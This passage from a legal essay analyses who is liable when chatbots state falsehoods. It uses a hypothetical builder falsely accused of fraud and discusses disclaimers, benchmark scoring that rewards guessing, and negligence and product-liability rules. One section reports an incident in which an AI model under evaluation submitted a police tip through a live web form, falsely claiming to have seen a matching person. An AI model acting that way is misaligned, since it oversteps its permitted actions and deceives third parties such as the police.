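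Such hedges are more like "should prove" than a warning under the chat window, because they appear only with some answers. They only work if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. If it was highly confident about Orrin's conviction, the homeowner would have seen no hedge.

There is less evidence about the general warning. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either that warning alone or a series of cards about the risks of chatbots, each with an example of a bad answer about health. Average trust in chatbots for health information was 3.13 out of 5 with the general warning and 2.73 with the cards. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. But people who saw cards were no more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment shows that a company can give a warning that has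 more effect than the general one, but every group saw a warning, so it can't show whether the general one has any effect at all. It also measured attitudes, not whether anyone noticed a false answer.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a much smaller study of 52 people, did include texts without a disclaimer. Moving the disclaimer or printing it in bold made no significant difference to how much people said it had influenced them. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. But participants who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as those who saw one. People evidently can't report this influence reliably, so researchers need to observe what they do.

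### An experiment that could settle it

An AI company could measure its warning's effect by randomly varying it among real users. Some would see no warning, some the standard line, and some a specific hedge next to any answer about a named person, a legal rule or a physical danger. Researchers would then ask users who had sought help with a practical decision whether they checked the answer and what they did. They would have to correct harmful errors quickly, or use a realistic simulation with money at stake for the riskiest questions. They would also have to count the true answers that users ignored, because a warning that made people distrust everything would prevent mistakes but make the chatbot less useful.

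If the standard line led many more people to check answers and avoid losses like the homeowner's fine, courts would have good reason to let it defeat her claim. If people acted on false answers just as often with the line as without it, a judge who called their reliance unreasonable would be demanding more care than most people take. If the specific hedge had a large effect, claimants could point to it as a precaution that a company using only the standard line had failed to take.

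The results for named people could be different. Researchers could count how many users dropped a builder after reading a false accusation, and how many of them checked it first. If the warning led people to call the town hall about permits but they still dropped the builder without checking, the warning would be a good defence against the homeowner's claim but a poor one against Orrin's. No experiment could show that Orrin should bear the loss because someone else ignored a warning, since that depends on whether a company may leave his reputation reliant on strangers checking what they read.

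## How much error counts as careless or defective

Every language model produces some false statements. If a developer had to pay for each one, the rule would in effect be strict liability, as Judge Cason said in *Walters*. To prove negligence or a defective design, Dale Orrin or the injured neighbour would have to show that a company could reasonably have avoided this kind of error. Whether it could depends on why models make such errors, how far companies can reduce them, and at what cost.

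### Why guessing pays

Most of the standard tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Kalai and colleagues argue that this scoring is a main reason why finished models still state falsehoods with confidence. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about the load a certain joist will bear. If it guesses, it earns 0.3 points on average, and if it answers "I don't know", it earns nothing. They show that under this scoring "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. A model that always said "I don't know" when unsure would score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guessed.

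A penalty for wrong answers changes the sum. If the test deducts 3 points for each one, the same guess earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model does better to say nothing. Kalai and colleagues give a general formula. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty should be *t*/(1 − *t*). That makes 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, which must be a slip.)

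"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. The paper proposes that the main tests state a penalty for wrong answers in their instructions, as some university entrance exams in India do. It argues that adding a few special tests for hallucination would achieve less, because a model that admitted uncertainty would still lose points on the other tests.

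Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the users. That is a fair point about a general-purpose model, but a retailer knows its application and customers quite well. It might accept 75% confidence about the colour of a roof tile and require 99% before its chatbot reports that somebody has a criminal record, which corresponds to a penalty of 99 points. The chatbot may not be able to estimate its confidence that precisely. A model's probabilities often match its accuracy just after pretraining, but post-training can make them less reliable.

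This research is useful to a claimant because it identifies a human decision. People chose how to score the model, even though no employee chose the sentence about Orrin. A developer could reply that the willingness to guess is useful in other tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) holds that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can still be worthwhile in work such as writing new software.

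### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built to measure guessing by AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering, hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model cannot search for anything and is told to answer only if it is confident. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

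In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The 59% rate means that when GPT-6.2 Astra failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time and otherwise declined or answered in part. The rate isn't a share of all answers, so a model that knows a great deal can have a high rate and still be wrong fairly rarely. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model, at 79%. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong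 ones. Subtracting a model's net score from its accuracy shows roughly how often it was wrong.

| Model | Right answers, out of all questions | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% |

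These numbers don't measure the chance that a retailer's chatbot will be wrong about a roof. Customers mostly ask easier questions, and the retailer can connect its chatbot to documents. The firm also drew its questions from authoritative publications, so presumably none are about small-town builders. Jackson and colleagues warn that their comparisons may not hold for other sets of questions.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. Gemini 4 Argon scored 15% in September and 4% on the new version of the test, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. OpenAI first posted a rate of 4.2% for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, and changed it to 2% a few hours later, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the announcement. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that its numbers would reflect its best estimate. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 51% for the same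 model.

Researchers do not agree on what a hallucination is. In one mathematical framework, which *Innovation* (2026) develops further, a "fact" is a statement that can occur in the kind of documents the model learned from. By this definition, if those documents include a newspaper's false report that Orrin is a fraudster, a model that repeats the report has not hallucinated. A libel court considers whether the statement is false, so an expert who cites a hallucination rate should first explain what the rate measures.

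An error rate of 0% can also be worthless, since a chatbot could achieve it by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a chatbot's net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025.

### Whether the difference shows a better design

A claimant who must show that a reasonable alternative design exists could point to the gap between 4% and 59%. If Google can build a model that seldom guesses, other companies presumably can too. The defendant would reply that Google's models also gave fewer right answers. When a model declines ten questions, each of which it had a 30% chance of getting right, it avoids seven wrong answers on average and loses three right ones.

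Some of the evidence fits that defence. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon guessed much less than GPT-6 Astra but also answered fewer questions correctly, 50% compared with Astra's 63%. Carbon then gained 10 percentage points of accuracy over Argon, but its hallucination rate was 11%, compared with Argon's 4%.

But a company can sometimes reduce guessing without giving up right answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. A person harmed by GPT-5.6 Sol could argue that OpenAI should have made the improvement earlier, although she would have to show that OpenAI knew how. On the current version of the test, the rate rose again, from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI might have a good explanation, but a claimant's lawyer would ask for it.

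A claimant's most useful comparison may be between two settings of the same product. Carbon's rate was 11% when users set it to reason at length and 4% at the medium setting. A rival's model differs in many ways from the one that caused the harm, so it proves little about what the defendant could have changed. A setting the defendant already offers is much closer to what courts mean by an alternative design. The claimant would still need to know how many fewer correct answers the medium setting gave.

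Whether a model should guess less, and so give fewer right answers, depends on how much harm its wrong answers do. In every 100 questions, Fable gave about 21 more right answers than Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones. Fable is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more. Fable is probably better for someone checking the date of a treaty. Carbon looks better for someone checking a builder's record, because a false report of a fraud conviction can lose the builder several jobs, while a true report that his record is clean saves a customer a little worry. The differences between models are thus weak evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is defective as a whole, but better evidence that its developer could have made it decline more often on a few kinds of question.

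### The Hand formula

American lawyers often express this kind of comparison with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that whether the barge's owner had been careless depended on the probability of an accident (P), the loss if one happened (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). The owner is careless if B is less than P × L. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

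The formula might apply to false claims about crime as follows, using hypothetical figures. A developer's chatbot answers a million questions a year about named private people. One answer in 2,000 contains an invented criminal accusation, which makes 500 a year. One accusation in ten causes its subject to lose work, and the average loss in those cases is $10,000. The expected loss is therefore 50 × $10,000 = $500,000 a year.

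The developer could install a filter that withholds any accusation unless the program has found a court record to support it. The filter costs $150,000 a year and stops 80% of the false accusations, so it prevents $400,000 of the $500,000 loss. A developer that did without it would be careless. Paying staff to check whatever the filter let through would cost another $600,000 a year, which would not be worth it because only $100,000 of loss remains. A court has to look at each precaution separately. If it added the two, it would compare $750,000 of cost with $500,000 of loss and wrongly conclude that the developer needed neither.

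The filter would also block some true warnings, such as one about a builder who was convicted but whose court record is not online. Suppose it blocks 200 of these a year, and each would have saved a customer $1,000. The full cost of the filter is then $350,000, still less than the $400,000 of harm it prevents. If each warning were worth $1,500, the full cost would be $450,000, and the developer could reasonably leave the filter out. Without measurements of how many true answers real filters suppress, both sides are guessing at this part of the calculation.

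Hand later wrote that courts can seldom measure these quantities, and American judges usually ask juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done, not to apply a formula. But an AI company is in a better position to measure them than a barge owner. It can test its chatbot on thousands of names, count the false accusations, switch on a filter and count again. A company that had never run such a test would find it hard to argue that the filter cost too much.

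A more serious objection is that the formula adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. If the filter is not worth its full cost, customers keep their true warnings and the company keeps its savings, while Orrin bears his loss alone. Under strict liability, the developer in the first version of the example would still install the filter but not hire the staff, since it would rather pay $100,000 in damages than $600,000 in wages. The number of false accusations would be the same, but their victims would receive the $100,000. If courts can set the standard of care accurately, the choice between negligence and strict liability may therefore matter less for how careful companies are than for who pays for the remaining errors.

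### One answer or the whole system

If a clerk had typed the sentence about Orrin without checking it, the clerk's excellent record would be no defence. Similarly, a driver who runs one red light in twenty years is liable for any crash it causes. Nobody is careless at the moment a chatbot replies, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce looks for carelessness in design, testing and deployment.

This approach treats machines more leniently than people in one respect. The law makes even conscientious people pay for their occasional slips, but a company with a carefully tested chatbot pays nothing for the occasional bad answer that its testing could not have prevented. The clerk could have looked up the conviction before he typed, whereas a developer cannot look up every answer in advance. It seems reasonable to judge each by the decisions open to them.

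A system's overall error rate can hide errors concentrated in one subject. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers and 1% are wrong. If 500 of the answers are about builders' criminal records and 200 of those are false, its error rate on that subject is 40%. Real models also perform unevenly across subjects. When Jackson and colleagues compared results in six fields, models from three different companies each came top in at least one. A court should therefore look at the narrowest group of questions that the company could have recognised and tested beforehand. That group could be questions about a named person's criminal record, but it could be questions about Dale Orrin only if he had already complained.

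The single answer still matters for causation, because Orrin has to show that the missing precaution would have stopped the sentence about him. An expert could test this by asking the same version of the chatbot the homeowner's question many times. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Researchers have used such inconsistencies to detect hallucinations. If one reply reported a fraud conviction for Orrin and the next a burglary conviction, the developer could have caught the error by having the program generate two answers and compare them, but this check would have missed the error if every reply reported the same 2019 fraud conviction.

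### What other companies do

In *Walters*, OpenAI benefited from unrebutted testimony that its efforts to reduce false output led the industry. The Hangzhou Internet Court likewise asked whether the provider had used common industry techniques. Courts have good reason to consider industry practice, because judges know little about training language models and a precaution that no company has adopted may not work.

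But an entire industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Hand, who also decided this case, held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

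The scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise is a plausible modern example. If nearly every developer trains its models to do well on tests that reward guessing, a company can match its competitors and still have neglected an easy improvement. The practice has begun to change. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience among the nine tests in its main ranking of models, so wrong answers now count against a developer's model. But the net score deducts only one point for each wrong answer, so by Kalai's formula a model benefits from answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. That threshold would be too low for a newspaper deciding whether to print an accusation of fraud.

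Custom is an especially poor guide to the care that companies owe to people like Orrin. Companies have a reason to protect customers, who can move to a competitor if they dislike wrong answers. Orrin is not a customer and may never learn which chatbot lost him a job, so competition does little to protect him. Custom is a better guide when a company does less than its competitors. If most retailers' chatbots declined questions about criminal records and this one answered them, the retailer would have to explain why.

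### Filters, source checks and corrections

A filter is the cheapest precaution, and how well it works depends on what it looks for. The clinic in Hamm only had to filter one word. A list of names, like the one that stopped ChatGPT from mentioning Brian Hood, protects only the people on it. The better filter for Orrin's case would look for a named person together with an accusation of crime. It would have protected him even if nobody at the retailer had heard of him. But it might catch "convicted of fraud" and miss "spent 2019 behind bars".

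A source check, which would have caught the errors about the Munich publisher and Wolf River Electric, compares an answer with the documents it is supposed to rest on. A company could hardly say that nobody knows how to do this, because testing firms already make such comparisons routinely. Jackson and colleagues had a language model mark every answer in their test against a reference answer, and they chose the model whose marks agreed best with those of human graders. In another of the firm's tests, which covers legal work, three judges compare each piece of work with its source documents, and a piece with a single material hallucination loses all credit, however good the rest is.

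Source checks can fail, since language models used as graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct, as Kalai and colleagues note. A check also helps only if the company decides what should happen when there is no source. Their analysis of why models err also applies to models that search for documents, so giving the retailer's chatbot access to court records would not by itself stop it from inventing a conviction when a search found nothing. The chatbot would also need a rule requiring it to say that it had found nothing. Such a rule would use computing time and leave some questions unanswered, but the retailer could limit it to subjects where an error would be serious, such as crime and the strength of roofs.

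Correction after notice is a different kind of precaution, because a complaint changes both sides of Hand's formula. Before the complaint, the company would have to search millions of possible errors to find the one about Orrin. Once it knows the name and the false claim, the burden is much smaller. It also knows that its chatbot has made this mistake and may well repeat it.

The cases of Wolf River and James Keene suggest that a complaint does not guarantee a lasting repair. A careful company would test its correction by asking the model about the person in several different ways, and would test it again whenever it changed the model. Suppose the test took an employee two hours and cost $100. If a repetition of the false statement would cost Orrin $10,000, the test would be worth doing if it lowered the chance of a repetition by more than one percentage point.

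## Which company should answer, and what the injured person can obtain

The developer, the retailer and the homeowner could each have taken precautions to prevent Dale Orrin's loss, but they needed a reason to do so. If none of them took any, a court has to decide who pays.

### Developer, deployer and user

The developer, the retailer and the homeowner each control part of the answer. Only the developer can change how readily the model guesses. The retailer chooses which subjects its chatbot discusses, which documents it can search and what instructions it follows. The homeowner chose the question, left out the size of her joists and decided what to do with the reply.

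They could also foresee different errors. The developer can measure how often its model invents convictions, but it may not know that a building-supplies retailer is using the model to advise on roof tanks. The retailer knows what its customers ask about, as the clinic in Hamm did. The homeowner knew how much water she was about to put on her garage, but less than either company about how often chatbots are wrong.

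The retailer gains most from a single conversation, because it may sell a tank, while the developer may earn less than a cent. But the developer collects its fee from millions of conversations and can spread a rare loss across them. Either company can try to insure itself, whereas Orrin could hardly have bought insurance against a falsehood from a chatbot he had never heard of. Such insurance may become harder to get. Claims Journal (2026) reported in July that insurers were increasingly interested in AI exclusions, clauses that remove AI risks from a policy.

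These considerations point to a different party for each false statement. The retailer was best placed to prevent the error about the roof, since it could have made its chatbot ask about the joists. The developer is more responsible for the invented conviction, although the retailer could have blocked the chatbot from discussing the subject. The homeowner's responsibility is greatest for the error about the permit.

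The best arrangement for victims is probably to let them sue both companies and let the companies divide the damages between them. Orrin can see the retailer's name on the website but may not know who supplied the model. The companies can agree in their contract which losses each will bear. But a large developer could make a small retailer accept all of them, and then the only company able to reduce the model's unsupported statements would have little reason to do so. The new European product directive partly avoids this, because a business that puts its own name on a product can count as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component is liable too.

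The homeowner could be a defendant as well as a claimant. She published the accusation herself when she showed the reply to her friends, so Orrin could sue her, although courts often protect an honest warning to someone with good reason to hear it. The neighbour's simplest claim is also against her, because she overloaded the roof. She is liable to him if she was careless to trust the chatbot. If her trust was reasonable, she probably isn't liable, but he can then use the American rule on careless information against the retailer, because that rule requires reasonable reliance. He might get nothing from either if she acted reasonably and the retailer took every sensible precaution.

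### Borrowing the rule for employees

An employer must pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. If a clerk had carelessly told the homeowner that Orrin was a fraudster, Orrin could sue the retailer without proving that it had trained the clerk badly.

The rule fits a chatbot badly because it makes one party liable for a wrong that another committed. The clerk broke a duty to take care, and Orrin could have sued him personally. A program has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the retailer would be liable under the rule. The Hamm court avoided this problem by treating the chatbot's answers as the clinic's own conduct.

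A court could instead ask whether a person who wrote the same sentence would have been careless. A person who reported a conviction without looking for any record of it would nearly always be careless, and a chatbot with no access to court records cannot check them. This test would therefore make a company liable for almost every invented conviction, which is close to strict liability.

A court would also have to decide whose employee the chatbot resembles. The House of Lords decided a similar question about a crane driver in *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour board had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm that loaded ships, and the driver injured a man. Although the contract described the driver as the firm's servant, the judges held the board liable because the firm could tell him which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane. By analogy, the developer would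 answer for how its model composes sentences, even when the retailer decides what the model works on. The analogy is weaker if the retailer has written pages of instructions about how to reply.

### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) keep the comparison with human agents but do not ask whether the program itself did wrong. They treat an AI system as an agent that creates risks without intending anything, and they judge the people and companies behind it. Their guiding principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human agent with an AI one.

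They would apply the principle in two ways. If a rule depends on intention, a court could presume that the program intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions. If a rule requires knowledge or recklessness in a human defendant, a court would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. Existing stricter standards would remain, so a company that used AI to manage money as a trustee would still owe its clients the highest care.

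For defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot to a defective product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model predicts text and cannot investigate a story as a journalist can. Different companies may pretrain the model, fine-tune it and offer it to the public, and each would owe a duty that fits its role. Designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test the output, and keep updating the system, and a warning would not excuse a careless design.

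Users would also have a duty to take reasonable steps to verify a chatbot's accusation before passing it on, so the homeowner should have checked before she told her friends. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that this duty may weaken once hallucinations become rare, but they are probably not yet rare for facts as obscure as a small-town builder's criminal record.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal gives Orrin less than their own principle requires. If a clerk writes the sentence, the retailer is liable for the clerk's carelessness, however well it trained him. If the chatbot writes it, Orrin has to show that the design was careless, and he may fail. The retailer would then have reduced its liability by replacing the clerk. To keep their principle, Ayres and Balkin would have to accept something closer to strict liability.

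The presumption of intention has the opposite problem. The retailer can foresee that some answers about roofs will be wrong, so a court that applied the presumption literally would treat honest errors as fraud. Ayres and Balkin would use the presumption only "where necessary", but they don't explain when that is.

American constitutional law raises a further objection. The actual malice rule protects people who might otherwise be afraid to speak, and Ayres and Balkin point out that a program is not afraid of anything. But the company that decides whether its chatbot may discuss senators can be deterred. They answer that speech gets the same protection whether a court starts from the speaker's rights or the listener's. This seems to work against them, because a senator who sues over a chatbot's sentence should then have to prove actual malice, as he would against a newspaper.

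*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes that courts treat some AI conduct as intentional. It cites experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and formed strategies, and it proposes factors for deciding when conduct counts as intentional under a particular legal rule. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the paper would attribute the conduct to identifiable people or institutions, including developers, deployers and users. A chatbot that kept disparaging outside builders to sell the retailer's own services might qualify, but a single invented conviction probably would not. Even if the conduct qualifies, a court needs a separate reason to attribute it to one company rather than the other.

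### A duty to tell the truth

Lawsuits like Orrin's start with an injured person, such as a homeowner who loses $2,000 because of one wrong sentence about a permit. But Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, worry about harm too spread out for anyone to sue over. It comes from what they call "careless speech", meaning plausible and confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Thousands of small errors could gradually damage science, education and what people in a democracy accept as true.

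They propose a legal duty on providers to align their models with truth through open, democratic processes. According to the University of Oxford (2024), this would include being open about the training data and the model's limitations, explaining how the company fine-tuned the model, and adding fact-checking and confidence scores to the output. Wachter argues that present incentives encourage companies to limit their liability and maximise profit, not to make the technology more truthful. The tests that reward guessing are one such incentive.

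No developer could meet a duty never to produce a falsehood, so the proposal makes sense only as a duty to take these steps. It would then be more like a safety regulation than a promise to each reader. Orrin would benefit if the steps prevented the accusation, but he would need a separate right to compensation if they failed. In the experiment, people who saw confidence scores judged medical answers no more accurately than people who did not, so the scores are also less promising than they sound.

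A more serious objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Engineers can settle whether a joist will bear a tonne, but a public body that decided whether a chatbot's account of police conduct was true could protect officials from criticism, as Alabama's libel law did in *Sullivan*. Democratic procedures reduce that danger but don't remove it, because a majority can also be wrong. The duty is easiest to defend if it covers how a company checks its answers, not whether disputed answers are true.

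### Suing the AI itself

If a chatbot were a legal person, Orrin could sue it. Delaware is considering a limited version of this idea. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) describes a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), whose daily affairs an AI agent would run. An AIC could own property, take on obligations and face lawsuits in its own name. It would operate under state supervision, keep a log of what it does and tell the people it deals with that it is a test. The scheme would expire after 30 months.

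Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of Norm Ai, a startup helping to build the framework, argued in Fortune (2026) that the legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They fear that without this form, autonomous businesses will move to places no court can reach. Norm Ai sells AI compliance software, so it has a commercial interest in the plan.

An injured person gains little from a claim against a company that has no money. The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), requires proof that the AIC and its owner will have adequate capital. The owner could still be sued for its own acts, but the AIC's creditors could not normally reach the owner's assets unless the owner had underfunded the business or used it for fraud or deliberate crime. Suppose an AIC with $50,000 ran the retailer's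 chatbot and caused losses of $80,000. Orrin and the neighbour would normally have to share the $50,000. If the retailer ran the chatbot itself, all the retailer's assets would be available to pay them.

In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan calls legal personality "neither necessary nor sufficient" for governing AI agents. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but they acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace, and the retailer already has such people.

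The plan faces some political resistance. *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about it on 26 October 2026. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nobody had introduced the draft bill as of 19 November. Quinn adds that it would exempt many of the records companies give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, so an injured person might have to sue to see them.

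### A false statement with no customer

In a recent case, one company was developer, deployer and user at once. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks and performed them on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form, and the model submitted a tip through it.

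According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote in the tip that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal.

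Carelessness fits this case much better than the argument that the company speaks through its program. Anthropic had sent a model to live websites that the company had not chosen in advance, and it could have forbidden the model to submit forms or used offline copies of the pages. It has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The argument that the company speaks through its program is weak because Anthropic had not given Claude the job of talking to the police or invited them to rely on it. The usual arguments about readers and customers do not apply, because the police had not asked a chatbot anything, accepted any terms of use or seen a warning that AI can make mistakes.

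But nobody seems to have a claim for damages, because the tip didn't name a suspect or mislead any detectives. Criminal law probably doesn't apply either. Pennsylvania's offence of false reports covers someone who pretends to have information about a crime while knowing that they have none, and no person at Anthropic knew that the model had sent the tip.

If the message had accused Orrin of the murder, he would have had a defamation claim in principle. Anthropic might then have relied on the law's protection for careless reports to the police. That protection exists to encourage witnesses to come forward. There was no witness here, so a court would have good reason to refuse it.

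### What the injured person has to prove

The tip also shows how much can depend on a company's logs, since without them probably no one would have learned where the message came from. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, ten weeks after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable.

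The homeowner kept the reply, which puts Orrin in a better position than most victims. A chatbot may give a different answer the next time, so a victim who repeats the question may not get the falsehood again. Anyone who finds a falsehood should save the whole reply, the exact question and the date. A lawyer should also write to both companies asking them to preserve their logs, the retailer's instructions and that version of the model before routine deletions or updates remove them.

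This material can help show which company caused the error. An expert could ask the homeowner's question 100 times with the retailer's instructions in place and 100 times without them. If 30 of the replies with the instructions accused Orrin and only 2 of those without them did, the instructions would be the likelier cause. If about 30 in each group did, the model would be the likelier cause. Without the old version, neither side can run the test properly.

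Orrin then has to show that the sentence caused his losses. The homeowner and her two friends can explain why they dropped him, but he would probably need the company's logs to find anyone else.

### Money, orders and corrections

Damages pay for past losses, but even a claim that would succeed may not be worth bringing. In the United States each side usually pays its own lawyers, so if Orrin lost $12,000 of profit on the three jobs, a lawsuit with expert witnesses on model design could cost him several times that. The homeowner could take her $2,000 claim to a small-claims court, as Jake Moffatt took his to a similar tribunal, but it would be hard to prove there that a company took too little care with its chatbot.

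An injunction can stop a company from repeating a false statement. Vetrugno notes that the Munich court refused to limit its order against Google to Germany, which matters when a company serves the same text in several countries. American judges are more reluctant to forbid speech and usually wait until a court has found it false. Orrin would need an order that covered rewordings of the accusation as well as the exact words.

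A correction is harder for a chatbot company than for a newspaper, which can print one for roughly the same readers who saw the original statement. A filter can keep future readers from seeing the accusation, but it doesn't correct what earlier readers saw. The company could use its logs to send those readers a correction. That would help Orrin more than a filter alone, but someone would have to search private conversations.

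European data-protection law lets an injured person seek a correction without suing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. Anyone can complain to a public authority without proving a financial loss. The authority can order a correction or impose a fine, which can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A victim who wants compensation has to go to court.

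Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, used this route after ChatGPT responded to a question about who he was with the false claim that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. On 20 March 2025 the Vienna privacy group noyb (2025) complained on his behalf to Norway's data-protection authority that OpenAI had breached the accuracy rule. The group wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the accusation and fine-tune its model to eliminate inaccurate results. A lawyer for the group, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, said a tiny disclaimer clearly wasn't enough.

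Ireland's Data Protection Commission has since become the lead authority. In late November 2026, twenty months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending. The last event it had recorded was an update from the Irish authority in June 2025.

OpenAI can block a specific accusation, but no known fine-tuning method eliminates every inaccurate result. The authority may therefore have to decide which steps were reasonable, much as an American court would in a negligence case. The accuracy rule protects only living people, not companies.

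### The three sentences under each rule

The table applies the main rules to the homeowner's case, as if each country's law governed it. The permit and roof sentences are not about a person, so defamation and data protection do not apply to them. American defendants might also raise Section 230 or the First Amendment.

| Sentence and rule | Who could sue whom | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant could recover | Gap |
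|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit or roof: fraud | Homeowner against either company | Someone there knew the answer was false, or made it without belief or care for its truth | Her losses | Nobody there read the answer |
| Conviction: US defamation | Orrin against either company, or the homeowner for repeating it | A false accusation that others read, and at least negligence | Lost jobs, humiliation and lost standing | Nothing if no reasonable precaution would have prevented the error |
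| Conviction: English defamation | The same parties | A defamatory statement that others read, and serious harm, but no fault | Damages, and often an order against repetition | A company that was not the publisher may have a defence |
| Conviction: German order against a direct interferer | Orrin against the company whose statement it was | A damaging statement that the company made its own (the company must show that it is true) | An order to stop | No money for lost jobs without proof of fault |
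| Conviction: EU data protection | Orrin complains about the company that handled his data | The data about him are inaccurate | Correction or deletion, with compensation only through a court | Slow, and untested for chatbots in Holmen's case |
| Permit: negligent misrepresentation | Homeowner against the retailer | A duty, carelessness and reasonable reliance | The $2,000 fine, less the permit fee and perhaps a share for her own fault | Probably no duty if she had asked a free general-purpose assistant |
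| Permit or roof: English Misrepresentation Act 1967 | Homeowner against the retailer, if it sold her the tank | The answer led her to buy (the retailer must prove a reasonable belief) | Losses that followed from the purchase | No claim against a company that sold her nothing |
| Roof: US rule on careless information | Neighbour or homeowner against the retailer, perhaps the developer | Carelessness, and reasonable reliance by the homeowner | Medical costs, lost wages and the garage | A clear warning could defeat both claims |
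| Roof: ordinary negligence | Neighbour against the homeowner | She took too little care when she loaded the roof | Medical costs and lost wages | Nothing if it was reasonable to trust the chatbot |
| Roof: US product liability | Neighbour or homeowner against either company | The chatbot is a product, and a defect in it caused the damage | Medical costs, lost wages and the garage | Courts disagree about what counts as a product, and the fine and Orrin's jobs fall outside |
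| Roof: EU product directive | Neighbour or homeowner against the developer, or the retailer if it counts as a manufacturer | A defect, damage and a link between them | The injury and the garage | Unclear whether a false answer is a defect or mere information, and the fine and Orrin's jobs fall outside |
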